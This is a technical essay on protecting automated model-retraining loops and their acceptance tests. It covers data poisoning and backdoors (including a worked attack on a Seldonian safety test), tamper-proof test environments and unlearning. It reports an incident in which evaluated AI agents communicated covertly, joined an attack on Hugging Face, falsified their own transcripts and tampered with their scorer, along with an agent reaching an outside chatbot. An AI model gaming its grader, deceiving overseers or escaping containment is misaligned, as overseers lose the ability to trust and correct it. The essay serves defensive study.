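In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's usual review, the updated model's scores on stored tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. Their checks did not include sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and no test in the release process measured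 it.

OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, despite a vague unease about it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly too agreeable. It endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, which OpenAI acknowledged could endanger mental health. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

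Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early explanation was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Similarly, Sanderson and colleagues found that two poisoned datasets can each look harmless in separate tests. Both cases are a reason to test the combined candidate as if every part of it were new.

The trial also seems to have shared a weakness with the training, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a trial. Measuring the candidate by its own training signal can show that training worked, but not that the signal was good. An attacker could also exploit this overlap by using false ratings first to train the model and then to get it approved.

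OpenAI afterwards changed its rules so that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the trial results look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an earlier trial with users who volunteer to give direct feedback. It concluded that no launch is "small". OpenAI had released only five major updates of this kind in about a year, so people had time to judge each one. A loop that releases several versions a day would have to limit human judgement to a sample of candidates, or to those that differ most from the current model.

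### Medical devices and rules agreed in advance

An operator under pressure to release a model can find a reason to excuse a bad result. Writing the acceptance rules before anyone has seen the candidate model makes this harder. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has built a system based on this idea.

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission for a significant change to a medical device, which would make frequent retraining impractical. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes an alternative in which the manufacturer submits a plan with the device and the FDA reviews both together. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without asking again. The current version of the guidance, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts for the plan: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing,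 testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer should set the acceptance criteria in advance and compare each new version with both the last version and the original. Suppose software that looks for fractures on X-rays originally finds 92% of them, and the plan allows each update to find up to half a percentage point less than the version before. After six updates, the figure could fall to 89% without any update failing the comparison with the last version, but the comparison with the original would show the decline.

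If a change fails the test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it should record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Otherwise, a manufacturer could keep retesting until the change passed by luck.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to keep test data away from the people and processes that develop the model. If they plan to reuse the data, they should explain how they will avoid learning too much about it. In its guidance, the FDA also asks about high-risk patient groups and about controls against someone maliciously adding or deleting data to affect the model. Plans may include fully automatic updates, although the FDA treats these as more complex and suggests limiting how far they can go.

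The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer who departs significantly from an authorised plan will probably need new permission. A plan works best for changes that its writers can foresee. A poisoned model that meets every criterion would still comply with the plan. The FDA also recommends publishing a summary of the test methods and performance requirements, which an attacker could read. Publishing the criteria does less harm if the test data stays secret.

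Other regulators may follow. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how its members could adopt such plans. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative-AI medical devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea. Its main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as AI in some products that already fall under safety law. An ordinary spam filter would probably not count. Three groups of provisions, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bear directly on retraining:

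- Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn in use. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops.
- Article 15(5) requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, and to the poisoning of ready-made components.
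- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider settled it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Under Article 13(3)(c), the provider must also tell customers about these changes in the instructions for use.

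The exemption in Article 43(4) works much like an FDA plan, but the article gives far less detail about what a sound plan contains. It does not mention comparisons with the original version or limits on reusing test data. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself, so an outside body may never examine the plan.

The requirements in Articles 13 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, under the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk rules had been due to apply.

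Article 43 is in a different section of the Act, which the postponement does not mention, so the delay, read literally, does not cover it. The article should still have little practical effect before the later dates, because the requirements that an assessment would check do not yet apply.

The Act will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that launched a hiring system in November 2027 and retrained it every night could argue that new data had changed the model's behaviour but not its design. If regulators accepted this, the rules on feedback loops and poisoning might never apply to the system.

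## Why the acceptance test needs a trusted environment

An FDA plan or an EU conformity assessment is worth little if someone can fake the test results it relies on. When the same machines, under the same account, train the candidate model, test it and record that it passed, anyone who takes over those machines can easily fake the results and approve their own model.

### The argument step by step

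The case for a trusted evaluation environment rests on five premises:

1. A candidate that passes the acceptance test goes into service.
2. The result depends on the reference data, the code that scores the answers, the model file that the test machine loads, and the record of the result.
3. Anyone who can change one of these four things can get a pass for an unsound model.
4. The retraining loop takes in data, code and models from people the operator has less reason to trust than its own testers.
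5. An attacker who takes over part of the loop can do whatever that part has permission to do.

The loop should therefore have no permission to change any of the four, or to read any part of the test that must stay secret.

In the mail provider's test, one small change to any of the four is enough for a false pass.

| Part of the test | A change that produces a false pass |
|---|---|
| Reference data | Relabel one company's messages as spam, so that blocking the company looks correct |
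| Scoring code | Skip every message on which the candidate and the incumbent disagree |
| Model file | Test a clean filter and deploy a different one |
| Record | Replace "fail" with "pass" |

A fully automatic loop directly deploys any model that passes the acceptance test. A false pass does less harm if an employee must approve each model or if only 1% of users get it at first. But the employee usually relies on the same test scores, so a forged result can mislead them too.

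The mail provider's training loop accepts messages and labels from anyone with an account, and probably code from public software libraries. A factory that retrains a model only on readings from its own secured sensors is exposed to fewer outsiders, so the argument for a trusted environment is weaker there.

Reading the test can be as harmful as changing it. Suppose the training job can read the 38,000 reference messages and adds them to the training store. The next filter may get 99.5% of them right because it has memorised them, but only 94% of new mail. A script that collects every labelled message it can find could cause this by accident. An attacker who can read the attack tests can choose a cue that they don't cover. The scoring code and the pass marks can usually be made public.

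### A safety test on corrupted data

Some learning algorithms contain their own acceptance test. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes one that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. It is a Seldonian algorithm, a type that lets users define unsafe behaviour and set the highest risk of it they will accept. The algorithm replaces the doctor's dosing policy only if past data show, with high confidence, that the new policy will not cause more episodes of low blood sugar. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays. In the experiments, it sometimes had enough evidence to change the policy after one month, and often after 100 to 150 days.

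*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same design to language models. The algorithm splits a dataset in two, chooses a candidate model with one part and runs the safety test on the other. The safety guarantee requires no knowledge of how the data is distributed, but it assumes the data is genuine. Because both parts come from one dataset, anyone who can poison the training data can also poison the test data.

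Pinar Ozisik and Philip Thomas studied this weakness in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). Their attacker adds invented records to make the test approve a policy worse than the current one. They found some existing methods extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records.

The sensitivity comes from importance sampling, which uses records made under the old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. If the new policy would choose a certain dose ten times as often as the old one did, each recorded day with that dose counts ten times. An attacker who knows this can fabricate records that carry the greatest weight.

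Suppose a test uses 10,000 recorded days, each scored from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and no day can count more than ten times. The old policy averages 0.5 and the new one would really average 0.4. To be 95% confident, the test subtracts a margin from its estimate, using a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality:

margin = 10 × √(ln(20) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.12

On clean data the result is about 0.28, below 0.5, so the old policy stays. The attacker then adds 240 invented days, each with a perfect score and a weight of ten. The estimate rises to (4,000 + 2,400)/10,240, or 0.625. After subtracting the margin, the result is 0.504, and the test approves the worse policy. The attacker has supplied 2.3% of the records. If every day counted equally, they would have needed about 2,300 invented days.

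Ozisik and Thomas propose an algorithm called Panacea, which caps the weights. They tested it on a simple grid world and on simulated diabetes treatment. With a cap of two in the example above, the attacker needs at least 840 invented days instead of 240, so the attack is harder but still possible. The cap also lowers the estimate for new policies that really are better, so the test will reject more of them. An operator who can collect test data by a route that attackers cannot write to gets more protection with less of a drawback.

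### A different file from the one that passed

A sound test of one model file proves nothing about another, even if the two are nearly identical. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network, can give a capable agent a backdoor. The altered agent runs the attacker's command when it encounters a particular cue. The technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

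An attacker who can write to the storage between the test and deployment, even briefly, could let the unmodified candidate pass and then alter it. The attacker could change just ten neurons, which in a typical model with 7 billion weights hold roughly 120,000 of them, or about 0.002%. Nobody would notice the change from the file's size or from a few trial questions.

Comparing the model file's hash at the test with its hash before deployment reveals any edit made in between. If an attacker inserts a backdoor before the test, however, the hashes still match. Microsoft found that frontier AI agents can identify such edits by their anomalous weights.

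Operators also change files for good reasons. Many compress a language model after testing it so that it runs faster, which changes the hash too. But *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone compresses it. The operator should therefore compress the model first and test the exact file that will go into service.

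### A model that is dangerous to test

Testing a candidate model can compromise the machine that runs the test. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, measured such an attack from beginning to end. Zhang trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison in the first and largest stage of training, and then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that works on a command line. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the agent built from the largest model responded to the cue by running the attacker's command on the machine it was working on about 92% of the time. The attack still sometimes worked with 0.0005% poisoned. Larger models were more vulnerable. In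 these models, a backdoor planted that early survived the later training that makes a model usable, a possibility Souly and colleagues had left open.

A mail filter only outputs a label, so it can do little damage this way. (Some older model file formats can contain program code that runs when a machine opens the file, so the provider should avoid them.) But a coding model has to run commands during the test to show that it can do its job. If the cue appears in a test task, the model may run the attacker's command on the test machine, and that command could change the score. The attacker has to guess what the test contains, which is easier if the tasks come from a public benchmark.

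The environment therefore has to confine the candidate model as well as block access from the training loop. The candidate should run in a disposable area that holds no scoring code, records or signing keys. A program outside that area collects the candidate's answers and scores them.

### Agents that went after their own scorer

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked an evaluation while taking it. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a given weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that serves as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could not be exploited.

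METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which both organizations published. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had worked out how to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

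Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the flag alone would have been enough to pass.

The agents then worked on three ways to fool the evaluation, which correspond closely to parts of an acceptance test:

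- They built easier versions of the software they were supposed to attack, which amounts to replacing the test data. METR never saw them get these versions into use.
- They tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. By 13 July the agents had not found a way to alter earlier entries.
- They tried to trick or tamper with the scorer, and extracted some information about how it worked.

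At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

The damage also reached OpenAI's own systems, which METR did not investigate. According to an OpenAI account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A system under test could therefore both change the test and read its secrets, the two kinds of access that the argument rules out.

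According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the compromise of Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI first detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the compromise ended. A loop that releases nearly five versions a day would put almost 30 new models into service in that time.

Nobody had poisoned these models, and they were not candidates for release. OpenAI notes that it was evaluating them in settings unlike production. The investigators had six days on site, left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and let OpenAI redact non-public information, though they believe their report discloses any important redactions. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. But the incident shows that current models can interfere with their own grading even without an attacker. They did so because they were trying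 to score well on tasks they could not solve.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages in how the company now handles its most capable models: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

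During research, OpenAI's models train without live internet access. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes three nested barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI does not claim that the barriers are unbreakable, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks.

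On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

A new system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That time excludes any delay before the order, so most of September's delay would have remained if people had still been deciding what to do. OpenAI has dealt with that delay separately by having the monitoring system pause the work automatically when a model reaches the internet. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier research models also stops. Similarly, an acceptance test should leave the incumbent model in service if no valid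 result arrives.

These stricter requirements slow releases. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed longer to satisfy its own safety standards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A loop that continues such training every five hours could follow such a rule only if one document covered many cycles.

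All this comes from the company's own account. Most of the containment measures isolate a model from the outside world, and would not by themselves keep poisoned data out of training. The safety review between stages is closer to an acceptance test, but how well it works depends on whether the model under review can access the evidence.

### A minimal design

The mail provider does not need anything on that scale. It could meet the conclusion of the argument with one extra computer and five rules:

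1. **Separate credentials.** The training machines can deliver a candidate to the test machine but cannot log in to it. Different employees administer the two. A change to the test needs the approval of two people.
2. **Reference data from another source.** Staff choose and label the test messages. The nightly batch never flows into them, and the training machines cannot read them.
3. **No network.** The candidate runs without any connection to the internet or to the provider's other systems, and the provider wipes its working area afterwards.
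4. **A signed result.** The test machine signs a short statement with the hashes of the candidate, the incumbent, the test data and the scoring code, along with the date and the outcome.
5. **A check at deployment.** The deployment machine verifies the signature and the date, then hashes the file it is about to install. If the hash differs from the one in the statement, it installs nothing.

Without the date, an attacker could reuse an old pass to bring back a filter that the provider has since withdrawn. The hash of the test data lets an auditor confirm later that the provider did not switch to an easier set.

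Signatures protect the result only if the loop cannot use the signing key. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a June 2026 attack in which attackers hijacked the publishing credentials of an automated build system and released malicious versions of 32 packages. The packages carried supply-chain integrity signatures because the attackers had taken over the system that issued those signatures.

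The loop receives only a pass or fail result for each candidate. Even this leaks a little information about the test set each night, so the set must be large enough to allow for repeated use. Developers will need more detail when a candidate fails, so staff can give them examples from a separate set that the provider doesn't use for approval.

Under this design, the incumbent stays whenever something goes wrong, so an attacker who can crash the test or corrupt the delivered file can block updates. The provider should raise an alarm when a result is missing and limit how many nights may pass without a result.

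### Proving which test ran

With this design, outsiders still have to trust the employees who run the test machine. That may be fine for a mail provider checking its own filter, but it is not enough if a customer or regulator wants proof, or if the test runs on a computer rented from a cloud company.

A trusted execution environment, which Atlas also uses, is a protected area of a processor that can supply such proof. It encrypts its memory, so even the machine's operating system cannot read it. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the code and configuration inside it and signs this hash, called the measurement, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The resulting attestation also includes a random number sent by the person who requested it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out three checks for that person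 to make: the signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement must match an approved version, and the random number must be the one they sent, so that no one can replay an old attestation.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a test system on this basis, for cases where a model's owner and its auditor do not trust each other:

1. The protected environment starts, attests to its own code and publishes a new encryption key.
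2. The owner uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data. Neither can see what the other has sent.
3. Software in the environment runs the test in a sandbox, so that a malicious model cannot interfere with the code around it.
4. The environment signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result, and publishes it in a public log.
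5. When someone later uses the model, another protected environment first compares its hash with the published one, and refuses to run if they differ.

The last step automates the check at deployment and lets each user confirm that they are using the model that passed. The paper points out that this also prevents honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

They measured the cost with Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

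| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected environment, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor, no protection | 202 | $0.12 |

Protection itself slowed the model by only about 10%. It roughly doubled the cost, because it required a larger machine. Most of the overhead came from having to use an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. Compared with the graphics processor, the protected test was about 110 times slower and 48 times more expensive. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times for the cost, but that figure compares an ordinary processor without protection to the graphics processor.)

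A test that takes a million tokens would cost about $58 and run for more than six days, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on a graphics processor. That is too long for a five-hour loop. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could cut the overhead to about five times, so this test would take around seven hours. An operator could shorten that by splitting the test across several machines. For a spam filter, which is much smaller, the overhead would hardly matter.

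Limited memory also forced the researchers to test a compressed copy of the model. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full model. The system can attest that the compressed file came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. If an operator deploys the full model, the test was run on a different file and its results may not apply.

### Trust in the hardware

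One objection is that attestation only moves trust to the processor's manufacturer and to whoever houses the machine. Schnabl and colleagues accept that their users have to trust the hardware vendor, which is Amazon in their prototype, and they cite several earlier attacks on such hardware.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published a more serious attack, TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from protected environments made by Intel and AMD. Some were attestation keys, which an attacker could use to forge a statement that a machine was running approved code. TEE.fail also showed that the attack could undermine attestation for Nvidia's protected graphics processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist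 physical attacks of this kind.

How much TEE.fail matters depends on the attacker, because the attack requires physical access to the machine and full control of its software. A spammer with 100 mail accounts has neither, and an attacker who has broken into the training machines over the network cannot physically reach the memory. But a company that tests its own model on its own computers to satisfy a regulator has both, as well as a motive to cheat, so attestation alone is weak evidence in that case. The regulator could ask for the test to run somewhere the company does not control, or have inspectors guard the machine.

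Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to break all of them. This makes the result more reliable but increases the risk of a leak, since breaking one environment is enough to expose the model or the test data.

### Isolated tests and real users

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated benchmark. If so, an isolated test misses some of the best evidence about a candidate model. Stored tasks are usually tidier than real work, and the test has no users to object when the model keeps asking questions instead of writing code.

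An operator can use both an isolated test and live results, as long as the isolated test comes first and live results can only count against a candidate. The mail provider would give users a filter only after it had passed in isolation, and would withdraw it if complaints rose. If good ratings could also override a failed test, an attacker with enough accounts could get the filter deployed by rating it highly.

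Replaying recorded work brings a test closer to live use by giving the model real tasks without access to real systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI replays records of past sessions with Codex, its programming assistant, to measure how a new model tends to behave before employees use it. A replay cannot show how a user would have reacted to a different answer, so an operator needs live use to learn that.

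OpenAI gets some realistic testing from its own employees, whose copy of the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk and monitors all use of frontier models at this stage. Employees are easier to trust than anonymous users, but they are not typical customers. The access makes the trial more realistic, but it would also expose valuable systems to a poisoned model, so an operator should grant it only to a candidate that has already passed testing in isolation.

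### Keeping guarded data current

Reference data that nobody can write to will gradually stop resembling real mail. A filter trained on this month's spam might then fail the acceptance test because it scores worse on last year's messages than the outdated filter it should replace.

The provider can renew the data without letting users control it. Each month, staff draw 3,800 recent messages at random from volunteers' mail and label them without seeing the users' answers. At five seconds a message, this takes a little over five hours. Attackers can still get messages into the sample, but only in proportion to the mail they send, and they cannot choose the labels. An attacker who sends 1% of the mail would account for about 38 of the 3,800 messages, and staff would mark most of those as spam.

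The provider should keep the old messages when it adds new ones. By the same formula, a sample of 3,800 new messages measures accuracy only to within about three percentage points, with a 0.1% risk of a larger error, so it can reveal a serious failure on current mail but not a small one. The older messages provide the precision needed to detect smaller failures, and keeping that set unchanged lets the provider compare tonight's filter with one from a year ago. If a candidate does better on recent mail and slightly worse on old mail, a person should decide whether the old kind of mail still matters.

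### A protected test of the wrong thing

A secure environment does not improve the test itself. Bicakci writes that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". It shows only that the approved model and scoring rules processed the unaltered input and that nobody changed the output. If OpenAI had run its April 2025 tests of GPT-4o in a perfectly protected environment, it would have obtained a signed pass for a model that flattered its users, because no test measured flattery. Likewise, a model with a hidden backdoor can pass a test that nobody has tampered with.

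In ExploitGym, many of the agents that began to cheat had been given tasks with no legitimate solution. Stronger isolation would have contained the agents better, but removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the reason to cheat. Test designers should therefore confirm that each task can be solved legitimately, for instance by having a person or another program solve it first.

Protection can also make a bad test harder to correct. If changing the scoring code takes weeks of approvals, staff who notice a new kind of harm will have to work around the test. The mail provider requires only two approvals, so staff can add a question within a day. Whenever the test changes, the provider should also run the incumbent model on the new version. If the incumbent fails too, users are already exposed to the harm, and rejecting the candidate will not remove it.

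## Undoing an update that should not have been accepted

A well-protected acceptance test will still sometimes pass a poisoned filter, and the mail provider may learn of it only when a customer complains. Restoring the previous night's filter may not help, because that filter may be poisoned too. Even if the provider finds a clean one, the poisoned messages are still in its store and can spoil the next night's training.

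### Four remedies

| Remedy | What the provider does | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Puts an earlier filter back into service | The poisoned messages in the store |
| Removal and retraining | Takes the poisoned messages out and trains a new filter | Any poison that nobody identified |
| Unlearning | Adjusts the current filter to act as if it had never seen the poison | Often part of the poison's effect, and the messages themselves unless staff also remove them |
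| Outside block | Adds a rule around the filter, such as "always deliver mail from this firm" | The poisoned filter, the stored messages and any harm the rule does not cover |

A block placed outside the model is usually the quickest remedy. The NCSC describes such rule-based controls as a common layer of defence. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025 was a similar stopgap.

### Dating the compromise

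Suppose a firm complains on 21 June that the filter blocks its invoices. Every night since 1 June, an attacker has added ten imitation invoices to the batch and reported them as spam, so the store now holds 200 of them. It took 120 to make the filter block the firm, so the filter trained on 12 June was the first to do so.

The provider can find the last sound version in four steps:

1. Run the firm's real invoices through the saved filters. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time, staff need about five tests to search 30 nights. They find that the filter of 11 June still delivers the invoices.
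2. Trace the stored messages that caused the error. The filter of 11 June had already learned from 110 of them, so it works for now but is not sound.
3. Look up when the server received each traced message. The earliest arrived on 1 June, so the last filter without known poison is that of 31 May.
4. Compare the hash of that filter's file with the signed record of its acceptance test, and run the current test on it again.

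Restoring the last sound filter requires dated batches, a saved model file from every night, a record of which data and code produced each model, and signed hashes of all of these. Identifying the date of that filter correctly depends on tracing all the poisoned data. If staff missed a poisoned message from May, the last sound filter is older than they think.

Amazon Web Services' *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends keeping versions of both training data and models, so that an operator can return to a known good one. A provider that kept only two weeks of filters would have none from before the attack. A year of nightly copies of a 100-megabyte filter takes only about 37 gigabytes. A loop as fast as Cursor's produces almost 100 versions in 20 days, each far larger than such a filter, so its operator might keep every recent version but only one a week from earlier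 months.

### How the poison comes back

If the provider restores the filter of 31 May and changes nothing else, that night's job will train a new filter on the whole store, including the 200 imitation invoices, and by morning the firm's mail will be in the junk folder again. The provider therefore has to pause retraining or quarantine the suspect data before it restores the old filter.

Quarantining everything since 1 June would remove 200,000 messages to get rid of 200. Removing only the 200 would keep the rest of the recent data, with the smaller problem that the store lacks some honest labels a sound filter would have collected, because the poisoned filter sent real invoices to junk folders from 12 June.

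A suspicious group of messages may still be dangerous even if a filter trained on that group alone shows no harm. In several settings in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor by themselves planted a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In a toy model, the clean examples resolved an ambiguity in the poisoned ones, which allowed the model to identify the backdoor's cue.

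### Tracing the responsible examples

A search for messages that resemble the firm's invoices might find most of this poison. Other poison looks nothing like the mail it affects. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method that starts from one wrong answer and works backwards through the training data:

1. For each training example, estimate how the model's weights would change if it had learned nothing from that example.
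2. Sort the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Make the model roughly forget one cluster, and check whether it becomes less sure of the wrong answer.
4. If it does not, treat that cluster as innocent and set it aside.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no more can be set aside.

In one test, the model's loss on the attacker's chosen answer was 0.09. A low loss means that the model gives that answer a high probability. Forgetting an unpoisoned cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, while forgetting the poison raised it to 6.91.

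Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. The poisoned examples it missed may matter little. In one case, removing them lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, while removing an equal number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02%. In the tests, the method also distinguished ordinary mistakes and evasion from poisoning without a false alarm.

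However, the standard backdoor tests used 10% poisoned data, while the mail provider's 200 messages are less than 0.02% of its store. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on code-completion models, with 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, only 20 poisoned ones. The method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files.

Their own method, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. It has a language model describe the unsafe code that a user reported, finds the 500 most similar training files and asks the language model which of them do the same thing. Removing the files it flagged cut the attacks' success to 3% or less. In one test it also flagged 40 clean files, about twice the number of poisoned ones. Losing 40 files out of 80,000 does no harm, but a flag alone is poor grounds for accusing a file's supplier. The method also relies on the poison resembling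 the harmful output. A spam filter outputs only a label, so CodeTracer would have much less to search for.

Both methods are vulnerable to false-flag attacks, in which an attacker invents or engineers an error so that the provider blames an innocent supplier and throws away good data. Both groups recommend that a person confirm the result. Shan and colleagues add that assigning blame requires reliable provenance records.

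### When some of the poison stays behind

Researchers judge other remedies against retraining without the poisoned data, but retraining works fully only if the operator has found all of that data. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm.

If the mail provider traced and removed 160 of the 200 imitation invoices, the remaining 40 would be too few to block the firm's mail, but the attacker would need only eight more nights to get back to 120. The provider would be safer quarantining everything from the accounts that sent the traced messages and closing those accounts.

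### Retraining only the affected parts

Retraining may take an hour for a spam filter and weeks for a large model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, shorten this by training a separate model on each part of the data, or shard, as in Levine and Feizi's voting defence. To remove an example, the operator retrains only the model that learned from it. Each model also learns its shard in slices, and the operator saves the model's state before adding each slice. Retraining can then resume from the last state saved before the bad example was added, and the example has no influence on the result.

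With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this made removal 4.63 times faster than full retraining on purchase records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, removal was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19 points, although starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points. The gain from sharding disappears once there are about three removals per shard.

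Bourtoule and colleagues designed the method for privacy requests and left poisoning out of scope. Its usefulness against poisoning depends on how the provider assigned messages to shards. If it had assigned them to 50 shards at random, the 200 poisoned messages would have reached about 49 shards, and sharding would avoid almost no retraining. If it had assigned them by account and the attacker used ten accounts, only about nine shards would need retraining. Ordering the slices by date helps in either case, because every affected filter can restart from its state on 31 May.

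*Descend or Rewind?* (2025) compares restarting from an earlier state of the model with continuing to train the current model on the remaining data. It finds restarting more suitable for nonconvex problems, such as training neural networks.

### Why unlearning fails on poison

Approximate unlearning methods try to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods on an image classifier and GPT-2, an older language model, with 1.5–2.5% of the training data poisoned. No method matched retraining across the different attacks, even though each received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

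The simplest method, further training on the clean data, worked well against general damage. In the worst case, poison had lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, and further training raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But it typically failed against attacks aimed at particular images, and overall accuracy would not reveal that failure. Some other methods did more harm than the poison, and two reduced the classifier to random guessing.

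Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poison shifts a model much further than the same amount of ordinary data, so undoing that shift takes more steps than the budget allows. Poison also shifts the model at right angles to the push from clean data. If poison has moved the model east, further training on clean data moves it north or south and leaves it almost as far east as before.

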